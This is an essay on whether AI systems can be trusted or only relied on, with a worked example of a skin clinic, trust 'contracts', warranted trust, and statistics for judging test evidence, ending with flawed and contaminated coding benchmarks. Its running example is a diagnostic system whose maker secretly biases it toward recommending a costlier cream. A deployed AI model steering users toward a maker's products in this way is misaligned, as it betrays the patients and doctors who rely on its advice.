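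Ryan supports the distinction with a story by Herman Tavani, who imagines a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to hospital, but the robot refuses to drive through a red light. Tavani feels let down but concedes that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its programming allowed nothing else. Ryan thinks we should expect this of something that people can only rely on.

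The conclusion follows from the premises, so critics have to reject at least one of them. The second is the easiest to question, because it assumes that any trust in AI must be a kind of trust that people place in each other. Ryan also worries that calling AI trustworthy lets companies escape blame, but a hospital can call a nurse trustworthy and still have to compensate patients for her mistakes. His worry is a good reason to use the word carefully, but it does not show that the description is false.

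Ryan limits his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and treats general AI as speculative. Today's chatbots handle a much wider range of work than the systems he had in mind, but that alone does not weaken his premises about feeling and responsibility, since a system could gain many skills without gaining either.

In the clinic's case, Ryan's view correctly implies that the maker is to blame. In a similar discussion of eBay, he says that users rely on the website's algorithms but trust the company and its staff. The clinic likewise relied on the system and trusted the maker, and the maker broke that trust. Ryan's view is less helpful in explaining what is wrong with the system. Suppose another clinic, which has never heard of the maker, buys the system second-hand. Its patients will overpay too, yet on Ryan's account the system is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy,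 and it reliably does what its designers intended.

### Obligations that come from a function

Simion and Kelp, who also made the objection to lists, want an account of trustworthiness that does not depend on human psychology. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and argue that machines have obligations because they have functions. A heart has no intentions, but its function is to pump blood, so there is a way it ought to beat, and a heart that beats differently is malfunctioning.

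An artefact can have a design function, which comes from what its designer intended, and an etiological function, which comes from the history that explains why things of its kind still exist. Knives have both, since their designers meant them to cut, and people keep making them because earlier knives cut well and were useful. Simion and Kelp hold that when the two conflict, the etiological function takes priority.

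They illustrate this with a cancer-detection system designed to crash whenever it encounters a common type of tumour. If the system's obligations came only from its design, it would be as trustworthy as one that detects those tumours, because it works exactly as its designer planned. But cancer-detection systems continue to exist because they recognise tumours, so this one fails to meet an obligation that its designer never gave it. The example also counts against extending Hawley's account to machines by treating a design as a set of commitments.

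On their definition, a system is maximally trustworthy at a task if it has the strongest possible disposition to meet its function-based obligations to do that task. The closer a system comes to this, the more trustworthy it is, and people can truthfully call it "trustworthy" without qualification if it comes close enough for the context. The theory also gives a reason for including a feature on an official list or leaving it off. A credit-scoring system ought to be explainable because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their scores. Many of a diagnostic system's workings need not be explainable, because most patients would understand little from an explanation.

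Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, accepts that functions can give machines obligations, but argues that Simion and Kelp's theory faces a dilemma about which functions count. A diagnostic system has the function of representing the world accurately. YouTube's recommender has the function of keeping people watching, and researchers have found that it disproportionately recommends conspiracy videos. If every kind of function counts, the recommender is maximally trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching, which Carter considers absurd. If only representing the world counts, the recommender no longer qualifies, but neither does AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes useful code and seems to have nothing wrong with it.

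Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reply that every function counts and that the result is not absurd. The recommender is trustworthy for keeping people watching, but not for preventing conspiracy theories, which is not one of its functions. They compare it to a gang member who promptly carries out the killings his boss orders. He is a trustworthy gang member, however abhorrent his actions. People have moral reasons to modify the recommender, use it cautiously or stop using it, but Kelp and Simion think these reasons do not affect how trustworthy it is.

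This reply is consistent, but it makes "trustworthy" much less reassuring, because the word now means that a system does its job, whoever the job benefits. The clinic's system is trustworthy at diagnosis and may also be trustworthy at selling the maker's cream. Whether it is trustworthy at recommending treatments depends on why treatment recommenders exist. If hospitals keep buying them because the advice serves patients, the clinic's system fails to meet an obligation, much like the one that crashes. But if these systems stay in use because drug companies subsidise them to increase sales, promoting products may be part of their function. The theory would then give us less reason to call the bias a malfunction as it became more common.

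Another critic, Rune Nyrup, tried to avoid such results by deriving a system's obligations from the norms that should govern the social practice it takes part in. Kelp and Simion object that machines also took over human roles in factories, and they find it implausible that those machines became subject to moral norms.

Another objection, from Fei Song, is that if we can trust AI systems, they can presumably betray us, which seems wrong. Kelp and Simion reply with Hawley's example of a colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. You can predict that he will bring them, but you are not entitled to them, so if he stops, he disappoints you but doesn't betray you. Betrayal requires a norm that entitles you to expect something. They argue that since functions create norms for AI systems, it may make sense to say that a system has betrayed someone.

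A machine needs more than a function to be trusted rather than only relied on. A function gives it a standard to meet, but it can fall short of that standard without wronging anyone. Few people would accept, for example, that a washing machine betrays its owner by flooding the kitchen.

Kelp and Simion also appeal to ordinary speech. People say they trust their own car and distrust the neighbour's old wreck, and anyone who agrees with Ryan has to explain why they are all mistaken. This is weak evidence, because everyday speech hardly distinguishes trust from reliance. Zanotti and colleagues note that people also say they trust their scales and rely on their cardiologist.

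### A separate kind of trust for AI

Zanotti and colleagues ask what the notion of trustworthy AI is for. They point out that accuracy is only part of what the European guidelines require. Some systems for detecting skin cancer, for example, matched or beat doctors in tests, but some performed significantly worse on dark skin. Regulators need a term that covers fairness, transparency and respect for people's autonomy as well as performance. "Reliable" is too narrow, so they propose "trustworthy" instead.

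They therefore distinguish trust in AI from trust in people. Both are based on reliability but require something more, and both matter when someone is vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome. In their example, a person climbs a rickety ladder held by a colleague, Jessie. Jessie might get distracted, but is morally obliged not to let the climber fall on purpose, which offers some assurance. With an AI system, the assurance comes from the ethical constraints on its design and use, including human oversight. The system needs no goodwill of its own, so Ryan's premises about feeling and responsibility no longer rule out trust.

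They rejected a single broad notion of trust for both people and machines because they thought it would lose what is distinctive about each. They also do not want a separate kind of trust for lifts and thermostats. They think AI is different because it makes or shapes important decisions, often without explicit instructions and in ways that people cannot inspect.

This account gives the clearest verdict, that the clinic's system is reliable but not trustworthy. The maker concealed part of the system's purpose, which prevented the doctors from making an informed choice. The verdict would be less clear if the maker had disclosed the preference on page 40 of the manual, because Zanotti and colleagues don't give a complete list of the ethical features a system needs to be trustworthy.

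They also consider whether it would be simpler to add ethical requirements to the idea of reliance and stop talking about trust in AI. They object that this might reduce ethics to a technical matter for designers, and that reliance does not capture risk and vulnerability. Neither objection is convincing. Their own account also requires fairness and transparency, much of which designers have to build in, and a patient who relies on a pacemaker is clearly vulnerable. Ryan could accept the same requirements as duties of the people who make and use AI. Much of the remaining disagreement between them and Ryan is about what to call a system that meets those requirements.

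### Trustworthiness as reliable competence

Another reply from 2023 revises Jones's definition so that a person is trustworthy if they are competent and respond directly to the fact that someone is counting on them. The reply holds that the definition requires responsiveness because people can choose not to use their competence, as when a skilled driver is too bored to concentrate. A machine makes no such choice, so the condition is unnecessary for machines, and using it to exclude them would be circular. Without it, a trustworthy party is one that is reliably competent. An AI system is then trustworthy if it is accurate, and stays accurate when conditions change, across all the uses a person has for it.

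One advantage of the revised definition is that it lets us compare taxi drivers without knowing which of them are human. But the charge of circularity against Jones is too strong. Jones includes responsiveness for a reason unrelated to excluding machines, which is that without it, trust would be hard to distinguish from confidence in someone's abilities.

The clinic's system also casts doubt on the claim that machines do not need the condition. Its maker, not the system itself, chose to withhold impartial advice, so a maker's wants can affect a machine's behaviour much as a driver's boredom affects his driving. Defenders of the revised definition can answer that competence sometimes includes more than accuracy. A competent psychologist keeps secrets, and a competent medical adviser is impartial. The clinic's system would then be a good diagnostician but a bad adviser. This answer works only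 if someone decides to test for impartiality.

### Why the dispute persists

Ferrario begins a December 2025 paper by calling it "somewhat disheartening" that the debate is still going on. One reason it continues is that philosophers have no agreed definition of trust between people. Each theory fits some cases and fails in others. Rational accounts don't easily explain why a small child trusts a parent without assessing the parent's competence, and Baier's doesn't easily explain why professionals often trust each other's skills without much concern for goodwill. Another reason is that applying any of these theories to AI needs its own justification. Anyone who starts from a theory that requires feelings will conclude that nobody can trust AI, without having shown that it was the right theory to use.

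Experiments have not settled the question either. Ferrario cites systematic reviews which found that research on trust in AI lacks a consistent, methodologically sound body of evidence. More data may not help much while researchers disagree about what they are measuring. Zanotti and colleagues note that philosophers would normally test a definition of trust against clear examples, but do not agree on which relationships are examples of trust.

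Ferrario proposes to start from reliance, which everyone accepts, and treat trust as a property of reliance that comes in degrees. The idea comes from earlier work by the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo. In Ferrario's example, a lung specialist named Bob uses an AI system to check X-rays for COVID-19. Before accepting or rejecting a result, Bob rereads the documentation, interrupts colleagues for second opinions and studies technical data through an interface that an engineer built for him. His colleagues make equally good decisions with much less checking, so they trust the system more. On this view, everyone who relies on a system trusts it to some degree, and their trust is higher when they put less effort into monitoring it and when they expect to gain more from relying on it.

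The link with monitoring is useful because researchers can measure how much people check the AI. The link with expected gain is more doubtful. Someone with an incurable disease may try a dubious health app because she has so much to gain, but that doesn't mean she trusts it. Ryan could also object that Ferrario has changed the subject, since Ryan never denied that people rely on AI with more or less checking. Ferrario does not expect to convince everyone, and suggests that trust may matter less than reliance in dealings with AI.

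In the clinic, doctors who have stopped checking the diagnoses and the recommendations have a high degree of trust in both. Ferrario also wants reliance to depend on what a system can do, and the doctors' reliance on the diagnoses meets this condition. The recommendations serve the doctors well if they want any cream that works, but not if they also want good value. In that case, relying on the recommendations is a mistake, and the doctors should have kept checking.

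### What turns on the answer

Under all of these positions, the maker is at fault for the £40,500, whether or not the system counts as untrustworthy. Doctors who prescribed the cream without comparing prices may share some of the blame. Ryan's concern is still worth taking seriously as a point about how people talk, because a supplier that advertises a trustworthy system encourages customers to say "the AI got it wrong" when something fails. Customers should ask for a contract that names the company responsible for each kind of failure.

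The clinic should respond differently to a failure if it makes sense to call it a betrayal. Suppose a new camera reduces the system's accuracy from 96 per cent to 85. The doctors would be disappointed, and the clinic could replace the camera or have the system retrained. An update could also remove the hidden preference for a cream, but the maker could add another one later, so the clinic has reason to doubt the maker's other products too. Durán and Pozzi point out that when someone breaks our trust, we can fairly demand an explanation or an apology. The clinic can demand both from the maker, but an apology generated by the system would be worthless.

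Philosophers also disagree about where the trust belongs. Durán and Pozzi's survey includes the view that people who seem to trust an AI system really trust its designers and developers. It also includes an intermediate view, from Philip Nickel, on which people trust an AI by giving it discretion to decide things, while its designers have the duty to meet their expectations. The clinic's experience supports directing trust at the makers, because they were the ones who could have acted differently. (Philosophers dispute whether trusting a company is more than trusting the people in it.)

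A buyer therefore needs evidence about both the system and its makers. Test results can justify relying on the system for a task, but they are weak evidence of what the makers wanted. Honest makers can also build inaccurate products. Evidence about the makers can go out of date if another company buys the product and changes it. The clinic should keep using the diagnoses, ignore the treatment recommendations, and require the maker to disclose any other commercial preferences before buying from it again.

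## Stating what the system is trusted to do and when that trust is warranted

The skin clinic has good reason to trust its system's diagnoses but no reason to trust its choice of creams, so it has to state what it trusts the system to do rather than ask whether to trust the system as a whole. It then has to find out whether that trust depends on how well the system does it. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) provide definitions for both steps in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They write of trust rather than reliance because people tend to treat AI systems as if they had intentions. Ryan would probably reply that those people are mistaken, but the definitions are just as useful to someone who prefers to talk about reliance.

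### The definitions, step by step

Each definition builds on the ones before it:

- A contract is the behaviour that a person trusts the system to maintain in a given context. It need not be a legal document, and it can cover anything useful, such as giving correct answers or keeping data private.
- A system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of maintaining it.
- A person trusts a system to keep a contract if she perceives it as trustworthy to that contract and accepts vulnerability to its actions.
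- Her trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. This holds if someone could, at least in theory, change the system's ability to keep the contract and thereby change her trust.
- Her distrust is warranted if she refuses to make herself vulnerable because she perceives that the system can't keep the contract, and its actual inability causes that perception.

The idea of a contract comes from Hawley's view that we trust people to meet commitments. This idea makes "trust that the system is correct" more precise. Suppose a tool that predicts whether loan applicants will repay is right for 90% of salaried applicants but only 10% of self-employed ones. If the two groups are equally large, the tool is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. A loan officer who knows only this average has no reason to trust the tool, but one who knows its accuracy for each group can trust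 it for salaried applicants. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a system to be correct depends less on its average performance than on knowing which cases it gets right.

Jacovi and colleagues hold that an AI system has no intentions of its own, so its developers' intentions show up in what it is able to do. The word "capable" therefore covers more than what the system could technically output. The clinic's system could have displayed the name of the £15 cream, but it recommended the £60 one. On this reading, the system as its maker built it was incapable of impartial advice, so it was never trustworthy to a contract that required such advice.

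Jacovi and colleagues' main example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a system's predictions because it has a good interface. Good interfaces and good models often go together, because a company with a large budget can afford both, but the interface does not make the predictions accurate. If the company put a worse model behind the same interface, the user would trust it just as much, so her trust is unwarranted even when the model is excellent. Such trust can be called induced, because something other than trustworthiness produces it. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study by Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface increased doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy.

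Trust in a system can be misplaced even when it leads to good results. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* compares such trust to trusting an excellent doctor because he is a distant friend of your sister-in-law. You will get good treatment this time, but the same habit would lead you to trust a bad doctor with the same connection. The article sets out eight combinations, according to whether someone trusts or distrusts a system, whether the system is trustworthy, and whether the person's reason is good. The only two sound combinations are trusting a trustworthy system and distrusting an untrustworthy one, each for a good reason.

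### What can cause warranted trust

People can't see a system's capability directly, so they have to infer it from what they can observe. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish intrinsic trust, which is based on a system's reasoning, from extrinsic trust, which is based on its behaviour. Similarly, a patient may trust a doctor because she cites respected studies for her advice or because she has a long record of correct diagnoses.

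A user can come to trust a system through its reasoning only if a faithful explanation lets her understand how it reached its output, and that reasoning matches her own idea of how to reason about the task. A layperson can easily follow every step of a small medical decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, but still can't tell whether those questions make medical sense. Sometimes a little knowledge is enough to judge the reasoning. For example, most people would be suspicious if the number of commas in a document affected what a system concluded about its content.

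Trust based on behaviour can come from test results, the system's record in real use, or the approval of an expert who has examined it. This trust is only as good as the evaluation behind it, which has to use cases like those the system will handle. An expert's approval leads other people to trust the system, although the expert may have nothing at stake and so may not trust it herself.

Evidence that a system fulfils one contract may not show that it fulfils another. The clinic's figure of 96 correct diagnoses in 100 is behavioural evidence about diagnosis, but not about the choice of cream. Either kind of evidence could have exposed the maker's preference. A faithful explanation would have shown that the manufacturer's name affected the recommendation, and a tally of recommendations would have shown how rarely the system chose the cheaper cream.

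### Writing the contract

A manager who says "we trust this tool" has made a claim too vague to test. Jacovi and colleagues insist that the contract be explicit, but they don't provide a form for it. The five-part form below is filled in with invented terms for the clinic.

| Part | The clinic's contract |
|---|---|
| Task | Identify the skin condition in a photograph, from a list of 20 common ones |
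| Users | The clinic's doctors, who also examine the patient |
| Conditions | Adult patients, photographed with the clinic's present camera |
| Error limit | At most 5 wrong diagnoses in 100 overall, and at most 8 in 100 for any group of skin tones |
| Exclusions | Treatment recommendations, children, and photographs that patients take at home |

Skin tones have a separate limit because an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose the system diagnoses 900 patients with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin, and is right about 882 of the first group and 78 of the second. It is right about 960 of the 1,000 patients, well within the overall limit, but it has misdiagnosed 22 per cent of those with darker skin. If the contract stated only that "the system will be fair", it would be unclear whether this is a breach, because fairness has several formal measures and, as Jacovi and colleagues point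 out, no system can satisfy all of them.

Conditions matter because a system can work well in one place and badly in another. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. By Durán's account, it succeeded in the United States, although some of IBM's claims were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the judgement of local doctors. Conditions can also change where a system is already in use. If the clinic replaces its camera, the contract doesn't cover the diagnoses again until someone has tested the system with the new camera.

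The contract names the users because the same system can produce different results when different people use it. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) point out that patients usually have to trust a doctor and an AI system working together. A patient may therefore be right to trust the pair only because the doctor does not fully trust the system. If the clinic let patients use the system to diagnose themselves at home, no doctor would catch the obvious mistakes, and that use would need a different contract.

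Exclusions let people distrust part of a system and still rely on the rest. Jacovi and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who was confident that his word processor would handle simple documents and equally confident that it would crash on long ones. He concluded that trust is not a single state. Jacovi and colleagues agree, and treat each contract as a separate dimension of trust.

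A user can also assume that the developer has accepted a contract when it hasn't, as the clinic may have done when it expected impartial advice about creams. Jacovi and colleagues chose the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer, and they ask developers to state which contracts their systems maintain. Until developers do this, buyers should write the contract themselves and ask the supplier to agree to it. The buyer also learns something useful if the supplier refuses a term.

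### Testing whether trust is warranted

The definition suggests an experiment to test whether people's trust in a system is warranted. Researchers measure trust, change how well the system actually works, and measure trust again. They might make the system worse, improve it, or replace it with one that is always right. Asking people how much they trust the system isn't enough, because someone who likes the interface and someone who has studied the error rate may give the same answer.

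Suppose a company builds two versions of a tool with the same interface, one right 95 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent. It randomly assigns each staff member to one version, tells them the correct answer after each case, and after a month counts how often they followed the tool's advice. If staff followed the better version 80 per cent of the time and the worse one 78 per cent, a 25-point difference in accuracy changed how often they followed the advice by only 2 points. Something else, perhaps the interface, must be causing most of their trust. If they followed the better version 85 per cent of the time and the worse one 40 per cent, their trust clearly responds to accuracy.

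Staff who never learn the correct answers have little chance to discover which version they are using, so figures of 80 and 78 per cent might reflect a lack of information rather than a fondness for the interface. The versions must also differ only in accuracy. If the worse one were slower, staff might abandon it out of impatience, and the company would mistake this for warranted trust. The company is also measuring reliance, which can differ from trust. A manager who ordered everyone to follow the tool could produce nearly equal figures whatever the staff thought of it.

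People in the experiment also need something to lose. By Jacovi and colleagues' definition, users trust a system only if they think it could fail them and would mind if it did. Many experiments don't meet this condition, because participants can easily find the answer themselves or don't care whether it is right. Jacovi and colleagues roughly rated seven sets of tasks that researchers use to study explanations of language systems, based on how long the text was and how much harm a mistake could do. Only two or three were both laborious enough and serious enough for questions about trust to make sense. One of these was working out from a medical trial report whether a treatment had an effect.

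In 2021 they wrote that methods for testing whether trust is warranted were underdeveloped. They cite a study by Kaur and colleagues, which found that even data scientists can develop unwarranted trust, despite understanding some of the mathematics behind the systems.

### How much should trust change?

Read literally, the definition counts trust as warranted in both versions of the company's results. It requires only that some change in the system's ability could change the user's trust, and 2 points is a change. Even people who treated the two versions alike would presumably give up on a tool that produced gibberish, so hardly anyone's trust would fail the definition. The definition also doesn't specify whether trust should rise or fall. If a less accurate version agreed with its users more often, they might trust it more, and their trust would still have changed because its trustworthiness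 did.

Ferrario and Loi make the related objection that a causal link between trustworthiness and trust "does not justify a specific level of trust". Trust can respond to accuracy and still be too low. Suppose the company's staff are right 60 per cent of the time on their own and can't tell the tool's good answers from its bad ones. If they follow the worse version, which is right 70 per cent of the time, in 400 of 1,000 cases and use their own judgement in the other 600, they get 280 and 360 right, or 640 in total. They would have got 700 right by always following the tool.

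Warranted trust therefore differs from calibrated trust, although Jacovi and colleagues note that some writers use the terms interchangeably. A clinic that trusts every program it buys equally highly will be well calibrated whenever it happens to buy a good one, but its trust won't be warranted. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review, philosophers distinguish "well-grounded" trust, their term for calibrated trust, from justified trust, so someone who trusts a system to the right degree by chance has only well-grounded trust.

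Another difficulty is that trust usually has several causes. A doctor may trust the diagnoses partly because of the published error rate and partly because the screens are clear. The definition makes her trust either warranted or unwarranted, but Jacovi and colleagues' own experiment measures a "level of warranted trust". The level is more informative, but it can mislead when either of two causes would be enough to produce the trust. If the doctor has read a convincing trial but would also have trusted the system for its screens alone, a fall in accuracy may leave her trust unchanged. The experiment would then suggest that her trust was unwarranted, although the trial gave her an excellent reason for it. This result would still be a useful warning, because she would keep trusting the system after it stopped deserving trust.

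The contract's error limit can repair the definition. Trust should stay the same while the system is within the limit and fall when the system exceeds it. The clinic's doctors need not react if accuracy slips from 98 per cent to 96, because the contract allows 5 errors in 100. If it drops to 85 per cent, they should go back to their own judgement, which is right 90 per cent of the time. A company that runs the experiment should write down in advance how far it wants reliance to fall, so that it can't treat every change as a success.

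### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) ask how scientists can be justified in believing the results of computer simulations that take far more steps than anyone could check. Philosophers call such a process epistemically opaque. Durán and Formanek's answer, computational reliabilism, adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that tends to produce true results. Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes you a good cup today, you can expect another tomorrow, but a good cup from an unreliable machine was luck.

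Since nobody can inspect every step, evidence of reliability has to come from outside the simulation. Durán and Formanek list four sources:

- Verification and validation check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements of the world.
- Robustness analysis checks whether models built in different ways agree.
- The history of similar methods shows which have succeeded and which have failed.
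- Experts judge whether the assumptions and results are plausible.

They consider expert knowledge weak on its own, because it can be idiosyncratic, and give more weight to verification and validation. As an example of robustness analysis, they describe two differently built simulations of an epidemic in Italy. The simulations gave very similar times for the peak of infections, but one produced an estimate of the share of people affected that was 5 to 10 per cent higher. The agreement supports the predicted timing more strongly than it supports either estimate of the size.

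Durán later extended the theory to machine learning and argued that accuracy is not enough for reliability. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a system to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a common measure of how well a system separates two groups. Durán denies that this score justifies believing that anyone is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances that the system did not take into account. He therefore wants evidence that a system fits established knowledge in its field, and that the relevant communities have debated and replicated its results. Someone using a contract would reach a similar conclusion because the score is evidence only of how well the system sorts those photographs, which is a different task from identifying people who have committed crimes.

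### Trust as reduced monitoring

Ferrario and Loi combine both of these accounts with an older idea, that to trust someone is to rely on them with little or no checking. They distinguish three forms of trust:

- Simple trust is relying on a system without monitoring it and without any belief about whether it is trustworthy.
- Reflective trust is believing that the system is trustworthy.
- Paradigmatic trust combines the belief with the lack of monitoring.

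The best case is paradigmatic trust that is justified and warranted. The user has good reason to believe that the system is trustworthy, its actual trustworthiness causes her belief, and the belief causes her to check less. An experienced doctor who has used a system many times, knows its typical errors and has discussed its design with the engineers might trust it this way. A colleague who shares her belief but still checks every diagnosis has only reflective trust. A doctor who stops checking because the system is easy to use has simple trust or unwarranted paradigmatic trust.

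The causal condition rules out some doctors who appear to trust the system. A doctor might have read about its excellent results in a journal and believe it is trustworthy, but not be free to check its output, although he wishes he could. His belief is then not the reason he doesn't monitor the system. A hospital that measured trust only by counting checks would wrongly classify him as trusting it.

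Counting checks can also make trust look lower than it is. A doctor may have to check every diagnosis because the hospital's insurer requires it, but it would be odd to conclude that she now trusts the system less. Mayer and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because it applies whether or not one can monitor the other party. The number of checks is therefore better evidence of trust when people can choose how much to check.

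### A user who knows nothing of the record

The three accounts disagree about someone who relies on a good system without knowing that it is good. Suppose a temporary doctor starts work at the skin clinic. Nobody has told her that the system is right about 96 patients in 100, and she has never seen any of its results. She accepts its first ten diagnoses without checking them, and all ten are correct.

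Under Durán's 2025 definition, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. The doctor is therefore justified in believing each diagnosis, whatever she knows about the system. The 2018 version of the theory is stricter about claims of reliability. Durán and Formanek allow someone to gain knowledge from a reliable method without first justifying the method, but they require a researcher who thinks a way of checking simulations is reliable to give reasons. By the same standard, the doctor may believe the diagnoses but has no grounds for assuring a patient that the system is reliable. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

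Ferrario and Loi would say that she has simple trust, which they consider neither justified nor warranted on the view that justification requires reasons the person herself has. They also read Durán and Formanek as recommending systems that someone has tested, rather than ones that happen to be reliable.

For Jacovi and colleagues, the answer depends on what she believes about the system and why. If she has no view about whether the system can keep its contract, she does not trust it, so the question of warrant does not arise. If she assumes that it works because it came with the desk, her trust is unwarranted. But she might assume that it works because her colleagues use it, and they might use it because they check its error rate every month. In that case her trust is warranted even though she has never seen the figures, because if the system got worse, her colleagues would stop using it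 and so would she.

These verdicts partly answer different questions. Durán's verdict suits people who want to know whether a diagnosis came from a sound process. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) applies the theory to patients and others who must decide whether to accept what a person and an AI system have produced together. A patient has more reason to care about the record of the doctor and the AI system together than about what the doctor knew on her first day.

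Ferrario and Loi's verdict is the most useful one for the doctor. Her first morning would probably have felt much the same if the system had been right only 70 per cent of the time, so a justification that depends on its reliability can't help her decide whether to check. She needs reasons of her own, or colleagues who would act differently if the system got worse. The clinic can provide both by showing her the contract and the latest error count when she arrives, and telling her who will warn her if the count goes over the limit.

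## Judging evidence from tests and past performance

The error count that the skin clinic shows its temporary doctor is only as reliable as the test that produced it. Four checks catch most problems with a test. Doing them in order helps, because running many trials is of little use if the test cases were the wrong ones.

### Four checks on a test

The first question is whether the test cases match the intended use. The clinic's contract covers adults whom its staff photograph in its own rooms. Textbook photographs tend to show clear and typical cases, so a good score on them is weak evidence about the clinic's patients. Skill at one kind of work also carries over badly to another. METR (2026), a non-profit institute that measures what AI models can do, reports that the tasks models can manage on a computer screen are only a fortieth to a hundredth as long as their software tasks.

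Test results may also not hold if conditions change after the test. A new camera is an obvious change, but the software around a model matters too. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. That score depended on a specialised harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. With the benchmark's neutral harness, the model scored 62.7 per cent. A buyer should therefore test the product its staff will use rather than rely on a score for the model inside it.

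The third check is whether the score measures what the contract requires. Suppose a supplier advertises 99 per cent accuracy but counts an answer as correct if the right condition is among the system's top three guesses. If the first guess is right only 88 per cent of the time, it is wrong in 12 cases out of 100, which breaks the clinic's limit of 5 even though the advertised figure is true.

Only then is it worth asking whether there were enough trials.

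### How many trials are enough

A hypothetical hospital pharmacy tests a tool that warns staff about dangerous combinations of medicines. It tries the tool on 300 prescriptions that each contain one, and the tool catches them all. The pharmacy would like to conclude that the tool never misses.

If the tool misses a share *p* of dangerous combinations, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tool that misses 1 per cent of them would therefore have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, chance of completing 300 trials without a miss. After such a clean result, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the hospital sees 2,000 dangerous combinations a year, the tool could miss about 20 of them.

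The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so the pharmacy would need about 3,000 trials without a miss to bring it down to 1 failure in 1,000.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 prescriptions came from 30 patients, with ten near-identical prescriptions each, the tool would tend to catch or miss all ten together. The pharmacy would then have something closer to 30 trials, and the failure rate could be almost 10 per cent.

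Tests that include some failures leave similar doubt. If the clinic's figure of 96 correct diagnoses in 100 came from only 100 patients, the true error rate could be nearly 9 in 100, well over the contract's limit of 5. Even with 40 errors in 1,000 patients, the true rate could be slightly above 5 in 100. Each group of skin tones has its own limit of 8 errors in 100, which has to be tested separately. The system would have to diagnose at least 36 patients in a group without a mistake before the clinic could be 95 per cent confident that the system met the limit for that group.

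### Calibration of stated confidence

Some systems attach a confidence level to each answer, which could help staff decide which answers to check. Suppose the pharmacy's tool also answers questions about doses. It gives 100 answers a confidence of 90 per cent, and 70 of them are right. The tool is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because a tool that was right 90 per cent of the time would almost never get as few as 70 out of 100 right.

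Calibration error extends this comparison to all of a system's answers. The tester groups the answers by stated confidence and, for each group, measures the gap between that confidence and the share of answers that are correct. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

Suppose the tool gave another 300 answers at 60 per cent confidence and got 195 of them right, which is 65 per cent. The gap is 5 points, so the calibration error across all 400 answers is (100 × 20 + 300 × 5) ÷ 400, or 8.75 points. The tester has to ignore whether the confidence was too high or too low, because otherwise the underconfidence would cancel out most of the overconfidence and the error would seem to be only 1.25 points.

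The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy can hide a larger gap at the confidence levels a user relies on. Suppose a pharmacist checks only answers with a stated confidence below 90 per cent. She expects 10 in every 100 unchecked answers to be wrong, but 30 are. The 8.75-point average hardly matters to her, because her decision about what to check depends on this 20-point gap.

A tool can have a low calibration error and still not help a user choose which answers to check. If it is right 70 per cent of the time and reports 70 per cent confidence in every answer, it has no calibration error, but its confidence scores don't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. Overconfidence is easy to correct once someone has measured it. If answers reported with 90 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time, the user can read "90 per cent" as 70 per cent, as long as the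 questions and the tool stay the same.

### Coding tests that graded wrongly

Developers test AI models often, but their tests still go wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real open-source software projects, became a standard measure of coding ability after OpenAI released it in 2024. A model receives the code and a description of a fault, and has to write a fix. Hidden tests then check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works.

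The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent).

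The most common flaw was a test that required details missing from the description. In one case the hidden test required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Other tests covered extra work. For example, one set of tests covered three faults when the description mentioned only one.

These 82 problems make up about 16 per cent of the full set. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84 per cent, so the leading models were already close to the highest score they could legitimately reach. Differences of a point or two between their scores meant very little.

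GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that a later release of the software had added. The hidden tests required this parameter, but the problem description did not spell it out. OpenAI then probed three models, including one from Anthropic and one from Google, and found that all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. Their training data had evidently included this material, a problem researchers call contamination.

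The over-strict tests fail the third check because they reject work that a customer would accept. Contaminated tests fail the second check because the model may have seen a published solution, and none exists for the fault a customer wants fixed.

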